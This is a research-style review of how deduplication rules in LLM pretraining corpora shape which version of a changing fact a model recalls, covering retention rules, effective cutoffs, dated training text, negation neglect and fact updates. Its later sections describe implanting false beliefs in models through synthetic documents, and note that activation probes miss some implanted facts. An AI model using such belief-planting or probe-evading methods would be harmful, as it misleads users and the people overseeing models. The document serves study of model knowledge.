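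Keeping the most recently crawled copy is often the best rule for facts that change when crawlers return to the same address. If a company's page named Marsh in 2019 and Tait in 2024, the rule keeps the version that names Tait. But if a crawler collects an outdated mirror after the current page, the rule keeps the mirror. Crawls do pick up outdated pages. A preview of the Olmo 3 web data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, includes a software manual from a 2020 crawl with the notice "You are viewing an old version of this page."

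In Olmo 3, the exact stage also interferes with the rule. Suppose that every June from 2019 to 2024, crawlers collected an unchanged mirror page naming Marsh, and that in December 2023 they collected a page naming Tait. The exact stage keeps an arbitrary one of the six mirror copies, together with its date. The near-duplicate stage then favors Marsh only if that copy is the one from 2024. If all six are equally likely, the chance is one in six, even though the mirror was the page collected most recently.

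The RedPajama-V2 rule sounds similar, but it checks only for exact copies, so it doesn't choose between versions. Weber and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact record of the hashes already processed. The filter catches every exact copy, but they set it to allow a 1% rate of false matches. Pages naming Marsh and Tait have different hashes, so both remain unless there is a false match. Working backward from the newest crawl only determines which of several identical copies counts as the original. The collection also includes MinHash signatures, so users can remove near-duplicates with their own rule.

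### Copies that never meet

A retention rule applies only to documents that the program compares. Many developers divide a corpus into parts, called shards, and deduplicate each one separately to save memory and time. According to the AI company Zyphra, the DCLM corpus was deduplicated within each of 10 shards, and the FineWeb-Edu corpus within each web crawl.

Deduplicating each crawl separately favors versions that stayed online for a long time. If a company's site named Marsh during 40 crawls and Tait during the next 10, then 40 Marsh pages and 10 Tait pages survive. A rule that keeps the copy from the newest crawl, applied to all 50 crawls at once, would leave a single page, naming Tait.

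Many copies in the Portuguese corpus were spread across different archive collections. Vinagre and colleagues first deduplicated each of the 71 collections separately, which reduced 731 million documents to 148 million. They then removed low-quality documents and deduplicated all the collections together. These two steps reduced the corpus from 176 billion tokens to 41 billion, partly because different collections contained crawls of the same sites from different times.

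Deduplication may also never compare documents from different sources. The Olmo 3 developers deduplicated their web pages and their academic PDFs separately. They describe no comparison between the web pages and their March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so a web mirror of an article could remain in the corpus alongside the Wikipedia version.

### How many versions survive in 32 shards?

Olmo 3's developers split its web pages into 32 shards "of approximately equal size" to remove near-duplicates. They don't explain how they assigned documents to shards, and the instructions for their software, allenai's *Duplodocus CLI*, don't give a rule either. The software can group documents by hash when it removes exact copies. If the developers cut the shards from files in that order, the assignment would be practically random, but this is a guess.

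Suppose it was random, and that each of the 100 Tarnbrook pages has its own footer, so that all of them reach this stage. A given page misses a given shard with probability 31/32. The chance that all 100 miss it is (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 4.2%. Each shard that receives any of the pages keeps exactly one, so the expected number of survivors is

$$32\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{100}\right] \approx 30.7$$

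About 31 of the 100 pages would therefore survive, although the developers compared every pair within the small clusters they found. The names on the surviving pages depend on the crawl dates.

| Crawl dates | Marsh | Tait | Misprint | Tait's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the name | 18.4 | 9.2 | 3.1 | 30% |
| All Tait pages newer than the rest | 9.4 | 19.7 | 1.6 | 64% |
| All Tait pages older than the rest | 24.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 7% |

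In the second row, deduplication keeps a Tait page in every shard that contains at least one, which is 32 × [1 − (31/32)³⁰] = 19.7 shards. The newest-crawl rule thus turns Tait's 30% share into a majority. In the third row, deduplication keeps a Tait page only in shards that contain no page with another name. With one global shard instead of 32, only one page would remain in each row, naming Tait in the second and one of the others in the third.

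If the pages have no individual footers, exact hashing leaves three pages, and the chance that they land in three different shards is (31/32) × (30/32), or 91%. All three versions would usually survive, with one copy each.

Other ways of assigning documents to shards would change these figures. If each shard held about three whole crawls, pages collected years apart would never be compared, so the newest-crawl rule could rarely replace an old version with a new one. If the developers had sorted pages by web address, the rule would have compared successive crawls of a site, but not the site with its mirrors. The calculation with 31 survivors is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of what the Olmo 3 corpus contains.

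### Removing repeated passages

Whole-document methods leave in passages, such as menus and legal notices, that repeat across otherwise different documents. Developers can find these passages with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the characters that follow it. Two copies of a passage start with the same characters, so they end up next to each other in the list.

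The *Olmo 3* developers ran this step after MinHash, on 56 or 57 new shards (their report gives both numbers). They looked for any string of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, that occurred more than once in a shard. Deleting only those strings would leave short fragments between them, so the developers also deleted any stretch of text that began and ended with repeated strings and was at least 80% made up of them. This step removed 14% of the text.

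This rule can delete the words that differ between two versions. For example, two 500-word Tarnbrook pages might survive in different MinHash shards and later share a shard. If the name that differs is in the middle, each page has about 1,500 bytes of repeated text on either side of it. The name itself is not repeated, but more than 99% of the stretch containing it is, so the program deletes the name too.

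If the name appears within the first 500 bytes of the page, the text before it is too short to count as a repeated string. The program then leaves the opening and deletes the rest of the page. The opening might be little more than "The chief executive of Tarnbrook Pumps is Owen Tait".

It isn't clear whether one page stays whole. According to the report's main text, at least one occurrence of each repeated string remains, but the appendix describes removing all of them. If one page per shard stays whole and pages are again assigned to shards at random, the 31 Tarnbrook survivors would fall into about 24 of the 56 shards, and about seven more pages would lose most of their text. The developers don't report a rule for which occurrence to keep, so this step may add a second, undocumented choice between versions.

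### Adding copies back

Some developers restore part of the repetition after deduplication. They reason that people copy useful pages more often, so the number of copies is some evidence of quality. Vinagre and colleagues give each surviving document a weight proportional to the size of its cluster, which anyone training on the corpus can use to decide how often to repeat it. They cap the weight for very large clusters, which tend to be spam or boilerplate. Zyphra also found that large clusters usually contain material such as repeated advertisements and license templates.

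When versions conflict, this weighting counts pages that disagreed with the surviving copy as if they agreed with it. If a random choice keeps one of the 100 Tarnbrook pages with an uncapped weight of 100, the name on that page appears 100 times and the other names never appear. There is a one in ten chance that the surviving name is the misprint.

Alrashed and Orabona also built a smaller corpus from clusters whose documents came from at least two source corpora, reasoning that a page that passed several teams' filters is probably good. But the pages in a cluster only have to share most of their wording. If one corpus contributes a Marsh page and another a Tait page, the cluster still qualifies, and the first page processed is kept as if both teams had selected it.

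The Olmo 3 developers also consider the number of copies a weak sign of quality, but they discarded it. Instead, they scored the remaining web pages with a quality classifier, dropped the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. This step can't favor the current version of a page, and it probably repeats all surviving versions about equally, because near-identical pages should get nearly identical scores.

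In the Hugging Face preview, the Olmo 3 data has fields for the number of exact copies, the size of the near-duplicate cluster and the crawl date. A researcher could use them to tell how many pages each kept page replaced, but not which names were on those pages. To learn that, developers would have to count the versions in a cluster before deleting anything. Allenai's software and that of Vinagre and colleagues both allow this because they can label near-duplicates without removing them.

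## Does deduplication change which version a model recalls?

Deduplication changes how many copies of each version a model trains on, so it ought to affect which version the model recalls. Most of the evidence comes from comparing how well a model predicts successive versions of the same page, not from asking it questions. The results suggest that removing duplicates can shift a model toward older text. No published experiment seems to have changed only the rule for choosing which copy to keep and then tested what the model recalled.

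### Dating a model by its Wikipedia

Developers usually report one cutoff date for all of a model's training data. *Dated Data* introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a resource that a model's predictions fit best. A model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and a tax code, and both can be years earlier than the reported cutoff.

To measure a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the researchers took 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a lower value means a better prediction. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average. Many of the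 curves of monthly averages have a broad dip instead of a sharp one, so the researchers advise treating the cutoff as a spread of dates.

They looked for the cause in the training corpora, which together held nearly 4 trillion tokens. For each article, they retrieved the ten best-matching documents and compared each one with every monthly version of the article. They counted a document as a copy if its edit distance from at least one version was less than 20% of its length, and assigned it to the month it matched most closely.

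The method gave the expected answer for models trained on the Pile, an open corpus of about 800 gigabytes. The Pile contains a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, deliberately repeated three times, and the models fitted text from that month best. Within a model family, small and large models had the same effective cutoff.

### Why a corpus from 2023 fits text from 2019

The first RedPajama corpus included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model trained on it fitted text from mid-2019 best. This happened because more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents that researchers found in the corpus matched versions from before 2023, mostly from web crawls. Older versions often appeared several times, while articles in the 2023 copy typically appeared once. The true share of old text may be higher, because the researchers used the newer wording as their search query and stopped at ten matches per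 article.

RedPajama's developers deduplicated the crawls by paragraph, yet ten identical copies of the article on Adam Sandler remained. RefinedWeb's developers excluded every page from wikipedia.org, but a model trained on that corpus still fitted Wikipedia text from around January 2020 best, because copies on other sites remained in the corpus. Two of these copies, both of an article on the Qing dynasty, differed only in their footnote numbers.

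Such small differences can cause MinHash to miss near-duplicates. If renumbered footnotes change one word in every 25, two copies share 20 of every 30 distinct five-word sequences. Their similarity is 0.67, below the usual threshold, so deduplication keeps both, although it keeps only one of two long copies that differ in a single name. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports the same weakness with pages that crawlers collect again after minor updates or formatting changes.

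The crawls contain a lot of old text. *RefinedGAW* (2026) measured this in repeated crawls of German academic websites. In February 2013, 92.4% of the tokens from web pages belonged to texts that no earlier crawl had collected. By June 2025 that share was 40.5%, and for PDFs it was 8.3%. A text counts as new if a single character has changed, so these figures understate how much the crawls repeat. However, an unchanged page isn't necessarily out of date.

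Deduplicating each crawl separately can leave a lot of repetition across crawls. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state media articles taken from a corpus deduplicated this way. Keeping only the latest crawl of each web address cut the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million, so each address had appeared nearly four times on average.

### The Pile with and without its repeated Wikipedia

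Pythia's developers trained one set of models on the ordinary Pile and another on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Deduplication also removed the deliberate repetition of Wikipedia. In *Dated Data*, the deduplicated model lacked the sharp minimum at March 2020, and its effective cutoff was earlier, closer to the dates of the older copies in the Pile's web crawls.

Suppose the Pile contains three copies of the March 2020 text of an article and one copy each of two older versions. The 2020 text makes up 60% of the copies. If deduplication removes only the two extra copies of the 2020 text, its share falls to a third, and the model trains mostly on the older versions.

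The models in this comparison differ in more than the number of Wikipedia copies they trained on. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), the Pile has 300 billion tokens and the deduplicated version 207 billion, but the developers trained both sets of models for the same number of steps. The models trained on the deduplicated version therefore went through it about one and a half times, a figure that *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) also gives. In the example, the model then sees the 2020 text about 1.5 times instead of three, and each older version about 1.5 times instead of once. MinHash could also have merged the 2020 text with an older version and kept the older one. *Dated Data* plausibly attributes the shift to the lost repetition, but the comparison can't rule out that MinHash's choice of which version to keep also contributed.

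### From whole articles to answers

An effective cutoff describes the wording of articles, and contested facts make up little of that wording. Suppose two versions of an article name different chief executives. A model might favor the newer name by 2 nats but favor the older phrasing by 0.5 nats at each of 20 other words. The older version then fits better by 8 nats, even though the model would give the newer name when asked.

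*Dated Data* also covers only models released up to early 2024. In 2026, Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated its Wikipedia test on five newer models and compared the results with the earlier ones.

| Model | Training data ends | Best-fitting Wikipedia text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B (Pile) | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 months |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 36 months |
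| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 months |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 62 months |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 months |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 37 months |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 months |

The original series of Wikipedia versions stops in April 2023, which could explain eight months of the gap in the newer models but not three to five years. Recent text did influence these models. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave them prompts such as "In 2021 there" and found the year at which the models switched from "was" to "is" or "will". Across all 13 models they tested, that year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia test. A model can therefore pick up the current year from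 its newest documents while its predictions fit much older versions of encyclopedia articles.

The researchers also asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, wording each question three ways. The base models gave a current answer 4% of the time, a real but older one 81% of the time, and a made-up one the rest of the time. The scoring was generous, because any answer that had been right on at least one day of 2023 counted as current. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions. These questions test which version a model recalls more directly than perplexity does, and the two sets of results agree. But all the models came from one family, and the researchers didn't compare different ways of deduplicating, so the result doesn't show how much deduplication contributed.

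Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated models' training cutoffs in *LLMLagBench* by asking 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and finding the point at which each model's answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B this was September 2023, although the paper gives July 2024 as the company's declared cutoff. For xAI's Grok-4 it was late 2024, in line with the declared date. The questions are about details of single events, such as the date of a death, so a wrong answer usually means that the model didn't learn about the event, not that it recalled an older version.

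### Less copying from heavily repeated text

Researchers first studied the effect of deduplication on memorization, meaning a model's ability to reproduce training text word for word. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on three versions of C4, a web corpus: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated strings of 50 or more tokens. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data.

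After one pass through the corpus, the model trained on the original version copied 1.93% of the tokens it generated from its training data. The two models trained on deduplicated versions copied 0.19% and 0.14%, at least ten times less. After two passes, they copied six to nine times less than the original model. Near-duplicates made up only about 3% of the documents in C4, so a small amount of heavily repeated text accounted for most of the copying.

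In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) later tested the same three models on passages grouped by how often they appeared in the original corpus. They gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. For passages that appeared fewer than 35 times, removing repeated strings lowered the rate of exact reproduction from 3.6% to 1.2%. Deduplication continued to reduce memorization for passages that appeared up to about 100 times, but not for those that appeared more often. They suggest this is probably because any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some copies.

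Popular encyclopedia articles fall into this most-copied group, and they also have many outdated mirrors. For these pages, deduplication may leave enough copies that the most common version still outnumbers the others. This is an extrapolation, because neither experiment tested contested facts. Lee and colleagues say they didn't study whether deduplication hurts tasks that require memory, such as answering questions without documents.

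The effect of deleting a document also depends on how many near-duplicates remain. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 small models on random quarters of a news corpus. For each article, they compared the accuracy of models that had trained on it with that of models that hadn't. Among about 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate, the difference tended to be smaller for articles with more near-duplicates (a correlation of −0.39). Removing one of 60 pages that name Ruth Marsh should therefore change little, while removing the only page that names Owen Tait could change a lot. But the measure averages accuracy over all the words in an article, so a change in one name would barely affect it.

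### One survivor from 100 pages

The effect of a full merge on the Tarnbrook Pumps pages would depend on the retention rule. Suppose the program puts all 100 pages, split 60/30/10 as before, in one cluster. The table applies the rules from the previous section and three others. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which documents a corpus of old Polish texts, keeps the longest document in each cluster. The state media collection keeps the latest crawl of each address. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping several documents per cluster to preserve variety in wording.

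| Rule | What remains of the 100 pages |
|---|---|
| Random choice | One page: Marsh 60%, Tait 30%, misprint 10% |
| First processed | One page, from whichever source the program reads first |
| Newest crawl | One page, the last one collected, whatever its text says |
| Longest text | One page: Marsh or the misprint, if nothing else differs |
| Newest crawl of each address | All 100 pages, if each has its own address |
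| Three pages at random | Tait on at least one of them 66% of the time |

When deduplication keeps one page at random, each version's share of the original pages becomes its chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 companies with the same split, where 30% of each company's pages name the successor. If a model trained on all the pages, matched its probabilities to these frequencies, and always gave its most likely answer, it would never name a successor. After random deduplication, a model that learned every surviving page would name the successor for about 300 companies, even though the process doesn't favor current pages.

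But the model might not learn a name from one page. On Christoph and colleagues' curve for facts with no conflicting version, the chance of recall falls from 46% with 60 appearances to 19% with one, so deduplication could leave the model unlikely to recall either executive's name.

Repeating the surviving documents from large clusters makes up for only part of this loss. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that repeats a document five times if it had 5 to 100 duplicates. On the same curve, five appearances raise the chance of recalling the surviving name from 19% to 29%.

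A newest-crawl rule favors Tait only if crawlers stop collecting some of the old pages. If the last crawl collects all 30 Tait pages and 10 of the 70 older ones in random order, the last page it collects names Tait 75% of the time. If it collects all 100 pages, Tait's chance falls to 30%, the same as under random choice.

Keeping the first page processed can have the opposite effect. If the program reads crawls from oldest to newest, the earliest version always wins.

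The longest-text rule can bias which name is kept. "Ruth Marsh" and "Ruth March" are each one character longer than "Owen Tait", so if the pages are otherwise identical, the rule drops the one naming Tait. Real pages also differ in menus and footers, which usually affect length more than a name does. An updated article may be longer because it has gained a paragraph about Tait, the new executive, but the rule could still keep an old mirror with a long footer instead.

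### Copied versions lose count, reworded ones keep it

Deduplication by shared wording reduces a hundred copies of a page about a company to one, but leaves the many independently written articles about it alone. It should therefore shift the balance toward versions that people restate in their own words. This is an inference from how deduplication programs work, and no experiment has measured the effect on the facts a model recalls.

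Suppose the corpus also contains seven independently written articles about Tarnbrook Pumps, five naming Tait and two naming Marsh.

| | Marsh | Tait | Misprint | Tait's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 62 | 35 | 10 | 33% |
| After, if a Marsh page survives | 3 | 5 | 0 | 63% |
| After, if a Tait page survives | 2 | 6 | 0 | 75% |
| After, if a misprinted page survives | 2 | 5 | 1 | 63% |

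Before deduplication, the copied pages decide the majority. Afterward Tait leads whichever page survives, so the retention rule no longer determines the winner.

The shift does not necessarily favor the current version, because older facts can attract more commentary, as Vladika and colleagues found for medical reviews. If five of the seven articles named Marsh instead, deduplication would leave Marsh ahead under every rule.

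Scanning errors and period spelling, like rewording, can keep a copy from being removed. In the Polish corpus, a clean transcription of one edition of a book and an error-prone scan of another in period spelling can share so few exact words that MinHash doesn't match them. Both editions are then counted, although they aren't independent sources for what the book says.

Two developments could weaken the advantage of reworded text. *CuraWeb* adds a second deduplication stage that groups documents by meaning instead of wording. If that stage grouped the seven articles with the copies, it would matter again which document was kept. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning push the models' weights in increasingly similar directions during training. Several rewordings may then act more like repeated copies in a large model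 than in a small one. It is unclear how this would affect which of two names a model recalls, since each rewording would still support its own version.

### The closest experiment

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, came closest to testing how deduplication affects facts that change. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 114 monthly web crawls in order, from May 2013 to July 2024, and drew half of each month's training text from earlier months. By default, they removed near-duplicates only within each month, because they were concerned that removing them across months would delete updated pages on which only a few key facts had changed.

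An additional test did compare text across months, in windows of ten months. The program recorded the text it had processed and dropped later matches, so in effect it kept the earliest copy in each window. If an article changed in the third month of a window, the program could discard the new version and keep the old one.

Li and colleagues tested the models by measuring perplexity on the proper nouns in Wikipedia passages that had changed between versions. The table shows the logarithm of that perplexity relative to a model trained on all the crawls together, as well as results for unchanged passages and for the documentation of two programming libraries. Lower values are better, and all the results are for text from about the same time as the newest training data.

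| Test material | Deduplicated within each month | Deduplicated across ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, changed passages | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged passages | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| PyTorch documentation | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.038 | 0.088 |

With stricter deduplication, perplexity on the changed passages fell by about 0.3%, slightly less than on the unchanged ones, so the expected harm to changed facts didn't appear. Li and colleagues suggest that removing more duplicates let the models train on more varied text within the same budget. For NumPy, though, perplexity rose by about 5%, perhaps because documentation was already scarce in the crawls and stricter deduplication removed more of it.

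This experiment widened the range of documents that the program compared, but it didn't test different rules for choosing which copy to keep. It also didn't score the old name against the new one. A model could predict names in changed passages slightly better on average and still prefer the outdated name in many of them.

*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared three ways of removing repeated passages from a web corpus, but it measured performance on general benchmarks rather than recall of individual facts. Keeping a single copy of each passage left the smallest corpus, about 800 billion tokens, and gave the worst results. *Rewriting History* (2025) tested individual facts by adding or removing relevant documents during training. Adding documents generally helped a model learn a fact and removing them generally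 hindered it, but neither worked every time, and the experiments didn't test two conflicting versions of the same fact.

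## Can dates, corrections or further training make a model recall the intended version?

Developers can make a model more likely to recall a chosen version by repeating that version more often or by training on the newest text last, but the documents still contradict one another. Adding a date to each document removes some of the contradictions. Developers can also mark the unwanted version as false, train the finished model further, or supply the answer in the prompt.

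### Dates that make both versions true

Adding dates can remove the conflict between documents that name different chief executives of Tarnbrook Pumps. "2019: the chief executive is Ruth Marsh" and "2024: the chief executive is Owen Tait" can both be true. A model that trains on these dated sentences can learn separate probabilities for each year, so it doesn't have to divide the probability for a single answer between the two names.

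Suppose all 30 Tait pages open with "2024" and the other 70 open with "2019". A model that matches frequencies gives Tait all the probability after "2024". After "2019", it gives Marsh 86% and the misprint "Ruth March" 14%. The lowest possible average loss drops from 0.90 to 0.29 nats. The remaining loss all comes from the misprint, because dates can separate an old truth from a new one but not a truth from an error made in the same year.

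In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) describe a problem they call averaging, in which a model trained on conflicting undated statements has low confidence in every correct answer. They proposed adding dates to the training text as a remedy. They further trained T5, an existing model that fills in missing words, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. One copy trained on text with a prefix such as "year: 2014", and another trained on the same text without it. They also trained nine separate models, one for each year.

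The test consisted of incomplete statements about a given year, such as one about which team Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2012. The table shows how much the answers overlapped with the correct ones, from 0 to 100, for versions of T5 with 737 million weights.

| Training text | Questions about 2010–18 | Questions about 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
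| Year prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix added only 1.5 points for the years the training text covered. Across all years, it made no improvement in a model with 110 million weights and added 2.1 points in one with 11 billion. The undated model also received no year as input, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dated training and how much from naming the year in the question.

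The undated model mistakenly named both past and future officeholders. It named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve for 2019, when Jerome Powell already held the post, and Theresa May as head of the British government for 2011, years before she took office. Dhingra and colleagues found that it often gave the more common or newsworthy name, regardless of which came first.

Dates made a larger difference when the researchers updated the models with an equal mix of articles from 2019 and earlier years. After 10,000 further steps, the model trained with dates did as well as one retrained on all the years for 300,000 steps. The model trained without dates also learned about 2019, but its answers about earlier years got worse.

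Zhao and Zhu found a similar benefit with invented biographies. Models trained on shuffled records needed fewer steps to learn a new value if the records included years, probably because a model can learn a value for 2024 without displacing the values for other years.

*TiMoE* (2025) builds the date into the model's structure. It combines several expert models and switches off those that cover years after the question's date. The best variants were about 3% more accurate on dated questions than other models of similar size, which received the date in the prompt. But those models had different training data, so the structure may not explain the whole difference.

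### Which date to write on the page

A wrong date can create a new conflict. If developers label an old mirror page with its 2024 crawl date, the model trains on the statement that Marsh was chief executive in 2024. Developers need the date the text was written, which many web pages don't include.

Even that date may not fit the content because, as Dhingra and colleagues point out, a news article can describe past events or announce future ones. Only about 3.9% of the sentences in their corpus mentioned a year from 2010 to 2018, so the prefix supplied an approximate date for nearly all the rest. That approximation works for a report that Tait has taken over, but a company history published in 2024 may discuss Marsh at length.

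The question also needs a date. Software could add the current date automatically, but *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* found that a date in the question often wasn't enough to make the model rank the newer name above the older one.

### Documents that carry a warning

The publisher of an outdated page can add a warning that the content is wrong instead of dating it. Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues tested in 2026 whether models learn from such warnings. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and had a language model write varied documents presenting each claim as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document stating that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

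For each claim, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights, on that claim's documents. They then asked it 50 questions, some designed to catch a model that was only repeating the documents, and counted how often the answers treated the claim as true.

| Training documents | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.5% |
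| Claim without a warning | 92.4% |
| Claim with warnings before and after the document | 88.6% |
| Claim with warnings and the true answer | 39.9% |
| Denial within the sentence itself (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |

The researchers call this failure negation neglect. The warnings had almost no effect on training, even when the researchers put one before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. But the model could interpret the warnings correctly in a prompt. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt of a model that hadn't trained on them, it treated the claims as true only 15.3% of the time.

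Other labels failed as well. A smaller Qwen model, with 35 billion weights, accepted the claims more than 97% of the time after training on documents that described them as fiction or gave them a 3% chance of being true.

Corrections that named the real winner, Noah Lyles, did better, more than halving the rate, although models still often believed the more plausible claims. Plain denials such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" worked best. The 7% in the table comes from documents stating that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. The model denied that Holloway was a dentist when asked openly, but sometimes chose "dentist" to fill a gap in a sentence. When the researchers excluded the words related to dentistry from the training loss, the rate fell to 1.6%, which suggests that repeating those words with Holloway's name had created an association.

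For Tarnbrook Pumps, a banner reading "This page is out of date" would therefore probably do little to stop a model from learning Marsh's name. "Ruth Marsh no longer runs Tarnbrook Pumps" should work better, but it still links Marsh to the company. "Owen Tait runs Tarnbrook Pumps" avoids that link and gives the correct name.

### Why the warnings fail

A model could predict these documents equally well by storing the claim as true or by storing it as something that a certain kind of document falsely asserts. To find out which of these training favors, the researchers first trained a model on the documents together with chat answers that denied the claim. The model learned to predict the documents and still deny the claim in conversation. Its loss on documents it hadn't trained on was 1.12, the same as without the denials. When the researchers then continued training on the documents alone,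 the model quickly began to assert the claim again. They conclude that training is biased toward storing such claims as true, but they don't explain why.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model can learn to discount text with an unreliable tag, but in their experiment other training examples had shown that the tagged definitions were wrong. The warnings about Ed Sheeran came with no such evidence, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

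It's also unclear how far negation neglect extends to pre-training, where documents about the same subject usually disagree. Models treat Harry Potter as fictional, perhaps because so many pages describe the books as novels. One of the researchers recalls an unpublished test in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence itself. After training, the model almost never asserted the least plausible claims. That test is closer to a corpus with conflicting versions, but the model's earlier training had already given it good grounds to reject those claims, and would give it none to reject Marsh.

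### Retracted papers

A retracted scientific paper often stays online with a notice above the original text, much like the documents in these experiments. The researchers ran rough early tests with real retractions. In some cases, a model repeated a paper's withdrawn conclusions when asked about the subject but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper directly.

They don't treat this as proof of negation neglect, because the training data may include copies from before the retraction and articles about the findings or the withdrawal, any of which could explain the answers. They suggest looking for a clear example in the open Olmo corpus. The example would have to be a paper whose copies nearly all carry the retraction notice, because if copies without it are common, repetition alone could explain why the model repeats the conclusions.

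### Writing new documents for the intended version

Developers can also train a finished model on text written to support the version they want. Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant false facts. For each fact, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including its causes and consequences. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and then revised them. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without them the trained model tended to bring up the new fact in answer to unrelated questions.

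They compared this method with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive instructions for each fact and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which calculates a targeted change to the weights that replaces one answer with another. They split each description into single statements and edited these into the model one by one.

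The study covered 24 false facts. Some were about events near the model's training cutoff, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a rival tour. Others were subtle technical errors or obvious falsehoods.

The researchers first tested whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks. After implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked for smart oven code and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents often applied the false temperature, but the edited models usually didn't. Editing often changed one aspect of a fact but not the rest of what the model said about it.

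They then challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the fact, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back. A Qwen model trained the same way still gave the 450°F answer after almost 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

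In the last test, the researchers trained probes on activations to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones. These probes classified many implanted facts as true, whether the facts came from documents or from a prompt. In a harder version, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and trained probes to tell the two groups apart. According to Slocum and colleagues' summary, these probes identified most of the false facts they hadn't trained on, but missed several of the recent events.

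The method worked least well on obvious falsehoods. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity, for example, might use the law in one task and reject it in another. The method worked well for recent events, and a change of chief executive is much more like those. Further training on documents about Tait should therefore be able to replace Marsh with Tait in the model's answers, provided the documents vary. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents carried over to new tasks better than training on paraphrases of a single description.

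The scores leave out answers that the judge, another language model, found ambiguous, so they may make the models look more consistent than they are. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also found that training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitudes on directly related questions but not its behavior in later tasks. That experiment measured attitudes, not recall, so it doesn't contradict the oven result, but it is a reason to test how a model uses a new fact as well as whether it can state it.

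The number of documents needed is another obstacle. At 40,000 per fact, teaching a model the 8,746 changes of office-holder in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* would take about 350 million.

### What an update does to other facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured how many correct answers a model loses when it learns a new one. They built a network of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, in which two facts are neighbors if they share a person, place or thing. They then fine-tuned models to accept a false replacement for a fact, for example that the capital of France is Lyon. The training set had 150 questions and answers about the false claim, and 500 about other subjects to limit the loss of correct answers.

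Before and after each update, the researchers asked about other facts up to five links away and considered only those the model had answered correctly before the update.

| Model | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.3% |
| All four together | 36.0% |

Similar names explain little of this. When two names were almost identical, the failure rate rose to about 64%, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the total.

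The popular facts in the study's title are those whose answer is also the answer to many other facts in the network. After a nearby update, all four models were more likely to start getting popular facts wrong than rare ones. Studies usually find that models have more trouble with rare facts. This result differs because it covers only facts that the models already knew.

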